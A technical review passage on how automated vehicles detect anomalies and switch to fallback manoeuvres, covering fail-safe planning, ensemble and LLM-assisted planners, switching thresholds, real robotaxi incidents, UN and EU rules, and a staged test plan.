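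Deciding how far to rely on traffic law is difficult. The oncoming car in the Cruise crash was speeding and drove straight on from a turn lane, so a set of only legal movements would have left out what it did. A set of all physically possible movements would have included it, but would also prevent the automated vehicle from making many ordinary turns across traffic.

Magdici and Althoff ignore vehicles behind the ego vehicle because they hold each driver responsible for not hitting the car in front. This may settle who is to blame for a rear-end collision, but an emergency manoeuvre that passes their check can still cause one, which is the danger Beyerer and colleagues warn about.

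Occupancy sets grow quickly. With a maximum acceleration of 10 m/s², a car can be up to 5 metres from where constant velocity would have taken it after one second, and 20 metres after two. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range* notes that longer horizons therefore make a plan more likely to fail the check, in which case the planner has to try again. The required horizon depends on how hard the vehicle is allowed to brake, and the paper's tests used 4 m/s² as a compromise.

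A fallback manoeuvre that brakes gently requires a much larger following distance. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s, the car ahead drives at 13.5 m/s and may brake at 10 m/s² at any moment, and the ego vehicle responds after half a second. If the ego vehicle also brakes at 10 m/s², it needs a gap of about 21 metres. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs about 51 metres. On a busy motorway, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that size.

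Later work has made the method faster and less restrictive. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites several papers by Althoff and co-authors, including two that compute fail-safe trajectories by convex optimisation, which computers can do quickly and reliably. *SanDRA* (2025) uses the approach to check driving decisions made by a large language model. It computes fail-safe plans in parallel, and each must end in an "invariably safe state", which stays safe indefinitely. On a highway, this can mean following the car ahead under a cruise controller proven correct, so the fallback doesn't have to end with the car stopped in a traffic lane.

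Fail-safe planning doesn't need a likelihood alarm, because the vehicle switches to its stored fallback manoeuvre when the planner can't find a new safe plan. An alarm can still help by triggering that manoeuvre earlier, so that the vehicle can brake more gently, or by making the planner drop its assumption that a particular driver will obey the rules.

### Planning for the most pessimistic model

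A verified stop is a drastic response to a doubtful forecast. An ensemble of models allows a more gradual one. In robust imitative planning, Filos and colleagues pick the plan whose lowest log-likelihood across the ensemble is highest:

plan = argmax over y of minₖ [ log q(y | x; θₖ) ]

A separate term, omitted here, keeps the vehicle on its route to the destination. The table shows how often the vehicle reached its destination without an infraction on the unfamiliar roads of the CARNOVEL benchmark.

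| How the planner scores a plan | Abnormal turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Highest score in the ensemble | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Lowest score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The benefit of an ensemble comes from requiring its models to agree, although on hills the average did better than the minimum. In the second row, a planner that uses whichever model rates a plan highest did worse on roundabouts than a planner with only one model, probably because more models give it more chances to find an overrated plan.

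The figures are also imprecise. Each column is based on 40 to 70 trials, with standard errors of up to 14 percentage points. The gain from 20% to 42% on roundabouts is about two standard errors, while the gain from 74% to 87% on abnormal turns is less than one. The improvement was more modest on recorded driving in Boston, where choosing by the lowest score reduced the average error of the chosen plan from 3.64 to 3.29 metres.

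Robust imitative planning does not meet the requirement at the start of this section, because it relies on the same learned models that the alarm has indicated may be unreliable. The vehicle still failed in 58% of the roundabout trials, so it would need an independent fallback for when this planner fails.

### Asking an expert

Filos and colleagues add such a step in a variant called AdaRIP. When the variance of the chosen plan's log-likelihood across the ensemble exceeds a threshold, an expert tells the vehicle what to do, and the vehicle follows the instruction and uses it to update its models. They set the threshold on validation data to give a chosen false-negative rate. On the CARNOVEL tasks where the original method did worst, the success rate rose with the number of demonstrations.

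The expert in these tests was the simulator's own autopilot, which responds immediately and has access to the position of everything around it. A human driver would need time to take over, and the experiment did not measure what happens during that delay. Filos and colleagues also mention defaulting to a safe policy instead of asking the driver, which would suit a vehicle with no one at the wheel.

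Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP, which updates the models on the road, needs many demonstrations and is prone to catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. Each update would also need a new alarm threshold. It would be safer to record the expert's answers, retrain the models later, and run a full set of tests before returning them to the road.

### Widening the guarded movements as forecasts fail

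Fail-safe planning is very cautious because it guards against everything another driver could do, while an ordinary planner guards only against behaviour that is likely under its prediction model. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) describes a method that adjusts between these two levels of caution according to how likely the observed behaviour was under the model.

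Their motion model predicts another driver's steering and acceleration as a bell curve with covariance Σ. The method replaces Σ with Σ/β, where β is the level of confidence in the model. At β = 1 the forecast is unchanged, and lower values make it wider. The lowest β in the tests was 0.03, which makes the standard deviation almost six times as large.

The monitor initially assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that confidence should be at its maximum and that it should be at its minimum. After each observed action, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the hypothesis under which that action was more likely. The confidence β is the average of the maximum and minimum, weighted by the probabilities of the two hypotheses.

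Suppose a driver's acceleration is three standard deviations from the forecast. The wide forecast gives this action a density about 14 times higher than the original forecast. Belief in the wide forecast rises from 50% to 93%, β falls to about 0.1, and the standard deviation becomes 3.2 times as large. If the next few actions match the original forecast, β rises again. No one has to choose an alarm threshold, because each surprise directly increases the vehicle's caution.

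The method then cuts the widened bell curve to a limited range of actions and computes every state the driver could reach within three seconds with those actions. Doing this from scratch would take too long on the road, so Nakamura and Bansal train a neural network in advance to give the answer for any range. A query takes about 4 milliseconds.

The tests used two scenes based on recorded data, with the ego vehicle approaching an intersection at 21 m/s. In one, a car makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane. With the original forecasts, the ego vehicle detected a possible collision only 10 metres before the stop line, braked at 10 m/s² and still crashed. With adjusted confidence, it detected the danger at 52 metres, two seconds earlier, and stopped by braking at 4.2 m/s². In the other scene, a driver runs a stop sign, and the ego vehicle detected the danger at 48 metres with adjusted confidence,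 compared with 6 metres with the original forecasts.

These gains are impressive, but Nakamura and Bansal looked for scenes where the forecaster would do badly and adjusted the minimum confidence by hand to work in both scenes. They did not measure how often the wider forecasts would cause needless braking in ordinary traffic.

The guarded range is also narrow, containing only the central 7.5% of the bell curve at each moment, a value chosen to make the results resemble those of an earlier method. Even at minimum confidence, it covers about the middle 41% of the actions that the original forecast allowed for in each control. The reachable area is still sizeable because the calculation lets a driver hold an extreme of the range for the full three seconds. But the guarantee doesn't cover a driver who brakes or swerves much harder than the range allows, whereas a set based on physical limits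 would include them.

### Letting a language model choose

In the systems described so far, engineers choose the fallback manoeuvre in advance. When several fallbacks are available, the best one can depend on what the strange object or event is. A language model might recognise it, but needs time to answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) presents AESOP, a system that keeps the fallbacks available while the vehicle waits for that answer.

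AESOP first uses a fast detector to compare the current scene with earlier normal ones. An object detector lists the objects in the camera image, and a small language model turns the list into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents its meaning. If no earlier embedding is similar enough, the alarm fires and a larger language model starts to assess whether the anomaly is dangerous and which fallback to use. The planner would also work with any other score that the vehicle can compute within one time step, including a trajectory likelihood.

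The planner continually computes a normal trajectory and several recovery trajectories, each of which ends in a region where the robot can safely remain. The recovery trajectories must be identical for the first K time steps, where K is the longest time the language model may take to answer. After an alarm, the robot follows this shared part, which in practice means it slows down while it waits. When the answer arrives, the robot can still carry out any fallback offered to the language model, or carry on if the anomaly is harmless.

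This makes false alarms much less disruptive. In some of their tests, Sinha and colleagues set the detector's threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores, so it would fire for about 5% of normal observations. At ten observations a second, that is 1,800 false alarms an hour, far too many if each one triggers hard braking. That rate may be more acceptable if most alarms lead only to a brief slowdown, although passengers would notice that too.

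Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot reaches the chosen region within a fixed time if the model of its own motion is accurate, the starting plan is safe and the language model returns an answer within K steps. In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP always reached the region that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that looked for a recovery plan only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%.

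The 100% figure measures whether the drone could carry out the decision, not whether the decision was right. In a separate test using written descriptions of air taxi scenes, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones when it reasoned step by step. When it answered without reasoning, it called for a fallback in 65% of the dangerous ones. Because it missed 11% of the dangerous anomalies even with reasoning, such a system should not be able to cancel an emergency stop on its own.

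In the simulation, the language model was assumed to answer within 1.5 seconds. In timing tests for the hardware experiments, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average, during which a car at 15 m/s would travel 47 metres. GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average, enough for the car to travel 283 metres. Newer models may be faster, but a remote model's response time also depends on the mobile network. Sinha and colleagues leave open what the robot should do if the answer comes too late.

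No car used the complete system. The driving tests covered only detection, using simulated scenes modelled on documented failures, such as those caused by a stop sign printed on a billboard. The best detector caught 95% of the anomalies with a false positive rate of 5%, but it received perfect lists of objects from the simulator. A detector that worked directly on camera images caught 86% at the same false positive rate. When its set of normal examples no longer included the routes on which the anomalies appeared, its false positive rate rose to 57% because it often flagged unfamiliar streets as anomalies.

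### Doing the slow reasoning before the alarm

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, FORTRESS, that avoids the wait by querying the large models in advance. It starts with general descriptions of fallbacks, such as "vacant road shoulders" for a car or empty flat roofs for a drone. During normal operation, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, finds places in the camera image that match these descriptions. A language model also lists broad types of danger, such as high temperature or being near a person, and FORTRESS stores the results.

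When the alarm fires, FORTRESS needs no further answers from the slow models. It compares nearby objects with the stored dangers by means of embeddings and searches for a path to one of the stored places. If no safe path exists, it tries another. On a drone's small onboard computer, the steps took the following times:

| Step | When | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible fallback locations | Before the alarm | 5.8 s |
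| List types of danger | Before the alarm | 3.7–15.7 s, depending on the model |
| Calibrate the safety check | Before the alarm | 3.9–5.4 s |
| Check safety of nearby objects | After the alarm | 0.011 s |
| Plan a path | After the alarm | 1.28 s |

Ganai and colleagues describe the steps after the alarm as instantaneous, but a car at 30 m/s travels 38 metres in 1.28 seconds. Unlike AESOP, FORTRESS does not keep a manoeuvre ready to use during this time. A car would therefore need a verified stop, or at least a plan to slow down, that it could start at once while it searched for a better place to go.

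Stored places also go out of date. At 15 m/s, a car covers 87 metres in the 5.8 seconds it takes to find them, so it may pass the shoulder before the location is available. The vision-language model sometimes returned unsafe places, such as spots near people or cars, so the path planner has to check each one again.

The only road-vehicle results are for written descriptions of scenes. With the best embedding model, the safety check correctly identified 83% of dangerous descriptions and 98% of safe ones. Asking a reasoning model directly gave 88% and 85%, but took much longer. The results depended heavily on the choice of embedding model, and the one that performed best on road scenes identified only 51% of the dangers when Ganai and colleagues tested it on data from a walking robot.

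FORTRESS outperformed a recovery planner based on AESOP at finding safe landing places for a simulated drone. But a drone above a roof has more freedom than a car in traffic. Ganai and colleagues leave moving obstacles and moving goals, such as merging into a lane of traffic, to future work. A car would face both on almost every route to the shoulder.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) applies a similar idea to ships, with a narrower role for the model. After an anomaly alert, a vision-language model receives an image with numbered manoeuvres drawn on it and picks one. If its answer is not in the required format, the ship holds its position by default. Limiting the model to a short list of prepared manoeuvres makes its mistakes easier to contain. A car also needs a default, but stopping on a motorway can be the most dangerous option. The car's default therefore has to change with the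 road and the traffic, which again requires a planner that keeps a safe manoeuvre ready without waiting for the language model.

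## When to switch and how to test the complete system

An alarm and a prepared fallback need a rule connecting them, which specifies when to start the manoeuvre, when to abandon it, and who decides that a stopped vehicle may drive on. Four states are enough for this rule. The vehicle follows its usual plan in the normal state, drives more slowly and leaves larger gaps in the cautious state, carries out the prepared manoeuvre in the fallback state, and waits in the stopped state.

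| Step | Condition (figures are illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Normal to cautious | The accumulated evidence passes a low threshold, or the monitor delivers no score for 0.3 s |
| Cautious to normal | The evidence stays below a still lower level for 10 s |
| Normal or cautious to fallback | The evidence passes a high threshold, or one extreme score coincides with a rise in the planner's cost, or the planner finds no new safe plan |
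| Fallback to cautious | The vehicle is still moving, has spent at least 3 s in fallback, the evidence is below the exit level, and the planner has a verified plan again |
| Fallback to stopped | The vehicle stands still with the parking brake on |
| Stopped to cautious | An authorised person confirms that the cause has gone and the way is clear |

The vehicle should need more evidence to enter fallback than to stay in it. Suppose a score fluctuates around a single threshold used for both entering and leaving fallback. With ten independent scores a second, the vehicle would enter fallback about 2.5 times a second and leave it just as often. If the exit threshold is three standard deviations lower, the same score drops below it only about once every 74 seconds.

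A cumulative sum also needs a cap. If strange traffic adds 1 nat per frame for 30 seconds, the sum reaches 300, and ordinary driving takes another 30 seconds to bring it back down. With a cap of 20 and an exit level of 5, it comes down in 1.5 seconds. A short lull could then end the fallback too early, hence the minimum dwell time of 3 seconds. The dwell time should delay only the steps back towards normal driving, because a vehicle that has just become cautious must be able to enter fallback on the next frame.

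While the vehicle is in fallback, the monitor should score the likelihood of the plan that the normal planner would follow if it had control, along with the motion of other road users. An emergency stop is an improbable plan, so a monitor that scored the manoeuvre in progress might keep the vehicle in fallback indefinitely.

### Weighing a hazard against a needless manoeuvre

The thresholds should depend on what each manoeuvre can achieve and what it costs. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, B the harm that the manoeuvre would then avoid, and C the harm that it causes in any case, such as the risk of a rear-end collision. The vehicle should switch when

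p × B > C

or, equivalently, when p is greater than C/B.

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a hard stop avoids 100 units of harm but causes 2, while mild slowing avoids 40 and causes 0.02. Let p be the probability that the harm would occur without intervention. Slowing is better than doing nothing when p exceeds 0.05%, and a hard stop is better than doing nothing when p exceeds 2%. A hard stop is better than slowing only when 100p − 2 is greater than 40p − 0.02, which means p is above 3.3%. Between 2% and 3.3%, mild slowing is therefore the best choice, even though a hard stop would be better than doing nothing.

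If one decision in 67,000 involves a hazard, the rough rate used earlier, it takes about 3.5 nats of evidence to reach the 0.05% probability for slowing and about 7.7 nats to reach the 3.3% for a hard stop. If evidence accumulates at 1 nat per frame and ten frames a second, the vehicle would start to slow about 0.4 seconds before it had enough evidence for a hard stop.

At a probability of 3.3%, about 29 out of 30 hard stops would be unnecessary. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has probably set C too low, for instance by leaving out injuries to standing passengers or the effect of repeated false alarms on public trust. The earlier limit of one false alarm per 1,000 hours is much stricter and implies a far higher C.

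B shrinks as the hazard gets closer, because late braking avoids less harm, and C rises when a lorry is close behind. A fixed threshold for hard braking will therefore be too high in some situations and too low in others.

*Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering* (Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez et al., 2026) applies a related rule in a real test car. The car stays in a nominal mode until its planned path and a pedestrian's predicted path lead to a collision. It then generates several braking and steering manoeuvres, estimates the risk along each, and picks the one with the lowest risk. Continuing as before is also an option, so a predicted collision does not force the car to act. The researchers confined the steering to the car's own lane and limited how fast it could turn, so that a human could regain control after a malfunction.

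### CARPAL's comparison with a backup plan

*CARPAL* (Huang, McGill and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar comparison to a car driven by a human. The system predicts where the driver will go, works out what a backup planner would do, and takes over only if the backup looks better.

It scores each position s on a trajectory by

r(s) = safety(s) + 0.1 × log P(s | driver's intention)

where the safety term grows with the distance to the nearest obstacle and levels off when that distance is large. The second term is a log-likelihood, which keeps the backup close to what the driver seems to want. Averaging r over a trajectory gives its utility. CARPAL estimates the mean and the variance of this utility for ten predicted driver trajectories and ten backup trajectories. To account for perception errors, the researchers generated the backup trajectories with obstacles added or removed at random.

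CARPAL does nothing if the driver's expected utility is at least as high as the backup's. If the backup's is higher, CARPAL takes over when both variances are small and only warns the driver when either is large.

A driverless vehicle has no one to warn, so it needs a different response in this last case. One of the scenes in which CARPAL only warned contained construction cones that were new to it. A likelihood monitor should detect this kind of scene, and a driverless vehicle should then enter the cautious state, since slowing down is worthwhile at a much lower probability of danger.

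The test of CARPAL used 30 hours of city driving recorded by a safety driver. The recordings contained no risky scenes, so the researchers created some by altering 10% of the test set. They either stretched the driver's trajectory by 20%, so that it sometimes hit an obstacle, or painted obstacles into the camera image. At a given false-alarm rate, CARPAL detected more risky cases than either of two simpler systems. One assumed constant velocity, and the other intervened only when it predicted that its own forecast would be accurate. The second system often failed to intervene in risky scenes because it predicted large forecast errors. An emergency system should therefore not require confidence in its forecast before it intervenes.

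On average, CARPAL improved utility by 35.6% in risky scenes. But this figure is based on CARPAL's own utility function, and the system never controlled a car during the test, even in simulation, so the result does not show how many collisions the takeovers would have prevented or caused.

The paper also claims an upper bound on the uncertainty of the combined system, which an assessor should not rely on. The bound is the sum of the entropies of the driver's utility and the backup's utility, and its proof treats these continuous quantities as discrete. If both utilities have a standard deviation of 0.01, each has an entropy of about −3.2 nats, so the bound is about −6.4 nats before the paper's allowance for estimation error. But a system that always left the driver in control would have an entropy of about −3.2 nats, which is above the bound. The bound therefore fails when both variances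 are small, which is when CARPAL takes over.

### The time available

At 15 m/s, a vehicle travels 7.5 metres during a latency of 0.5 seconds, which includes processing and the build-up of brake pressure. Braking to a stop at 6 m/s² takes another 18.8 metres, for a total of about 26 metres. The 1.7-second detection delay calculated earlier for strong evidence adds about 26 more.

| Situation | Distance needed to stop |
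|---|---|
| 15 m/s, latency only, braking at 6 m/s² | 26 m |
| The same with a detection delay of 1.7 s | 52 m |
| The same delay, braking at 4 m/s² | 61 m |
| The same delay, braking at 6 m/s², already slowed to 10 m/s | 30 m |

The last row shows the main reason for having a cautious state. Even with the full detection delay, a vehicle that has already slowed to 10 m/s can stop within 30 metres, only slightly more than a vehicle at 15 m/s needs with no detection delay.

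De Vita and colleagues tested their score one second before impact. A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s is then 15 metres from a stationary obstacle. Braking at 6 m/s² without latency doesn't prevent the collision, but it reduces the impact speed to 6.7 m/s. That removes 80% of the vehicle's kinetic energy, which could well save a life. With a latency of 0.5 seconds, the impact speed is 11.6 m/s and braking removes only 40% of the energy.

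### When stopping does the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. According to the recall report that Cruise filed with NHTSA the following month, the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so it tried to pull the car over instead of keeping it stationary.

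The vehicle had already stopped, and the harm came from moving again after the system misjudged what had happened. This is a reason to add another rule to the state machine. After any contact, the vehicle should go directly to the stopped state and should not move again, even to the kerb, until a person has checked around and beneath it.

During the San Francisco power outage of 20 December 2025, some Waymo vehicles waited too long at junctions. According to Waymo, its vehicles treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage produced a surge of requests, and some vehicles added to the congestion while waiting for an answer. Waymo paused the service.

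A likelihood alarm could easily make such an event worse, because one unusual condition would raise the score in every vehicle at once. If 100 vehicles stop together and ten remote operators each need two minutes per restart, the last vehicle waits 20 minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. Fleet companies should therefore employ enough remote operators to handle simultaneous alarms, and let vehicles creep out of a junction before they request remote help.

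Needless hard braking has also led to injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Zoox in 2024 after two of its vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into them from behind. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 to correct the software. The flooded-road recall was for the opposite mistake, failing to stop.

The Cruise pullover and the Waymo stoppages are not known to have involved a likelihood trigger, but they are still relevant because a fallback manoeuvre can cause the same harm whatever starts it.

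### Rules on fallback, handover and false braking

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* says the rules don't cover driver-assistance systems and that countries voted on two identical sets of them. One set falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals, and the other under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. The US, Canada and China voted for the set under the 1998 agreement.

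The first set, draft UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in late 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) issued a notice giving member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

These rules leave developers a lot of freedom. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass/fail tests. According to a proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements determine when a vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition" (the UN's term for a minimal risk condition), but not how or where. The forum's working party was still reviewing the guidance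 in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The events in San Francisco make one gap in the reporting duties important. In April 2026, the engineering body SAE pointed out that the text does not require a report when a vehicle completes its stop in an unsafe place or when a conflict occurs on the way there (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). An operator that wants to learn from such stops will have to log them voluntarily.

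The older UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping with a driver on board, gives the clearest figures for handover times. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. At 15 m/s, the car covers 150 metres in that time. During the manoeuvre, the car should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s². The regulation reserves harder braking mainly for an imminent collision, which it defines as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid. A likelihood alarm without a measured collision course would not meet that definition.

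*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, and its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. As adopted in 2022, it aims to keep deceleration at or below 4 m/s² during a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it allows the vehicle to leave the stopped state only after self-checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. Self-checks alone seem too weak a safeguard after a collision, because Cruise's software misidentified what its vehicle had hit.

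The United States relies mainly on guidance and recalls. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft global rules in January, partly to decide how they might relate to future U.S. action. The agency also intends to update its guidance on automated driving systems, according to *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026) from AAMVA, the association of North American vehicle authorities.

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA adopted in 2024 with compliance due from September 2029, tests for false braking in two harmless situations, a steel plate on the road and a gap between two parked cars. The system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking (about 2.5 m/s²) in either. These two tests cannot show how often a likelihood alarm would fire in ordinary traffic, and the Zoox recall suggests that a vehicle can have a serious false-braking problem that such tests might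 not reveal.

### A test sequence

Because the rules set few fixed limits, developers should write down before each stage which result would stop deployment. Otherwise they may be tempted to adjust the limit to match whatever the system achieved.

| Stage | What to measure | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Entries into each state per hour, by road type and weather | More false fallbacks than agreed in any common condition |
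| Injected anomalies | Misses by type, and the slowest 5% of detection delays | A type of anomaly that the vehicle should handle but detects too late |
| Closed-loop simulation, with and without the monitor | Collisions prevented and caused, impact speeds, stopping places | More expected harm with the monitor at real-world frequencies |
| Silent running on the road | The same rates as in replay, latency on the vehicle's computer, hazards missed | Rates well above those in replay, or latency beyond the time budget |

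Log replay runs the monitor on recorded drives that were not used to train it or set its thresholds. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 hours without a false fallback support a claim of at most one false fallback per 1,000 hours. The replay should include the whole state machine, because a monitor with few false alarms could still keep the vehicle in the cautious state half the time. Replay cannot show what would have happened after a switch, because the recorded traffic doesn't respond to the vehicle's braking.

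For the second stage, engineers insert anomalies into the logs, such as a swerving car, a track that jumps sideways or a road user who appears late. They should measure the detection delay from when the anomaly begins, not from when it becomes obvious. The average delay is a poor measure of safety because the slowest detections lead to collisions. The engineers should add each delay to the latency and the braking time and check whether the vehicle could still have stopped. They should also cut off the monitor's input to confirm that the system responds cautiously when the score is missing.

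Closed-loop simulation is the first stage in which the vehicle acts on the alarm and other road users react. Each scene should run twice from the same starting conditions, once with the monitor and once without, to show which collisions the monitor prevented and which it caused. A drop from 40 collisions to 25 could mean that it prevented 15, or that it prevented 22 and caused 7, which would need an explanation. A third run with a simple time-to-collision trigger would show whether the likelihood adds anything.

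Simulated tests contain a much higher proportion of dangerous scenes than real driving does, so their results need reweighting to match the road. Suppose the monitor prevents a collision in 50 of every 1,000 dangerous scenes and causes one collision in every 10,000 ordinary scenes. If the road has 1,000 ordinary scenes for each dangerous one, then 1,000 dangerous scenes come with a million ordinary ones, and the monitor would prevent 50 collisions and cause 100. In a test with 1,000 scenes of each kind, it would prevent 50 and cause an average of only 0.1.

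During silent running, the monitor operates in real vehicles and records what it would have done, but cannot apply the brakes. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving ten hours a day collects 3,000 hours in three days. Three days would cover only one season and perhaps one kind of weather, so the trial should last much longer than it takes to collect those hours. Reviewers should examine every fallback the monitor would have triggered and every case in which a safety driver or another system intervened but the monitor would not have.

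None of the four stages tests the real brakes on a real alarm. The UN's global technical regulation requires track tests as well as virtual and road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A track test with soft targets fits best between simulation and the first active drive. After that, it makes sense to activate the cautious state first, with a safety driver on board, and to add hard braking only once the mild alarms have a good record.

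Hodge and colleagues describe two further safeguards. Independent testers should verify the model before deployment, and the developers should plan how to respond to the monitor's alerts, from taking immediate action to repairing the underlying fault. After retraining the motion model, the developers should test it in log replay again.

### Use by operators

No operator is known to have reported using trajectory likelihood to trigger a fallback manoeuvre. Waymo's onboard trajectory checks and its researchers' suggestion to measure surprise on board come closest. Operators publish little about their internal triggers, so some may use likelihood without saying so. Tolksdorf and colleagues' test car shows that a real vehicle can carry out the steps from forecast to emergency manoeuvre, though its trigger is a predicted collision rather than trajectory likelihood.
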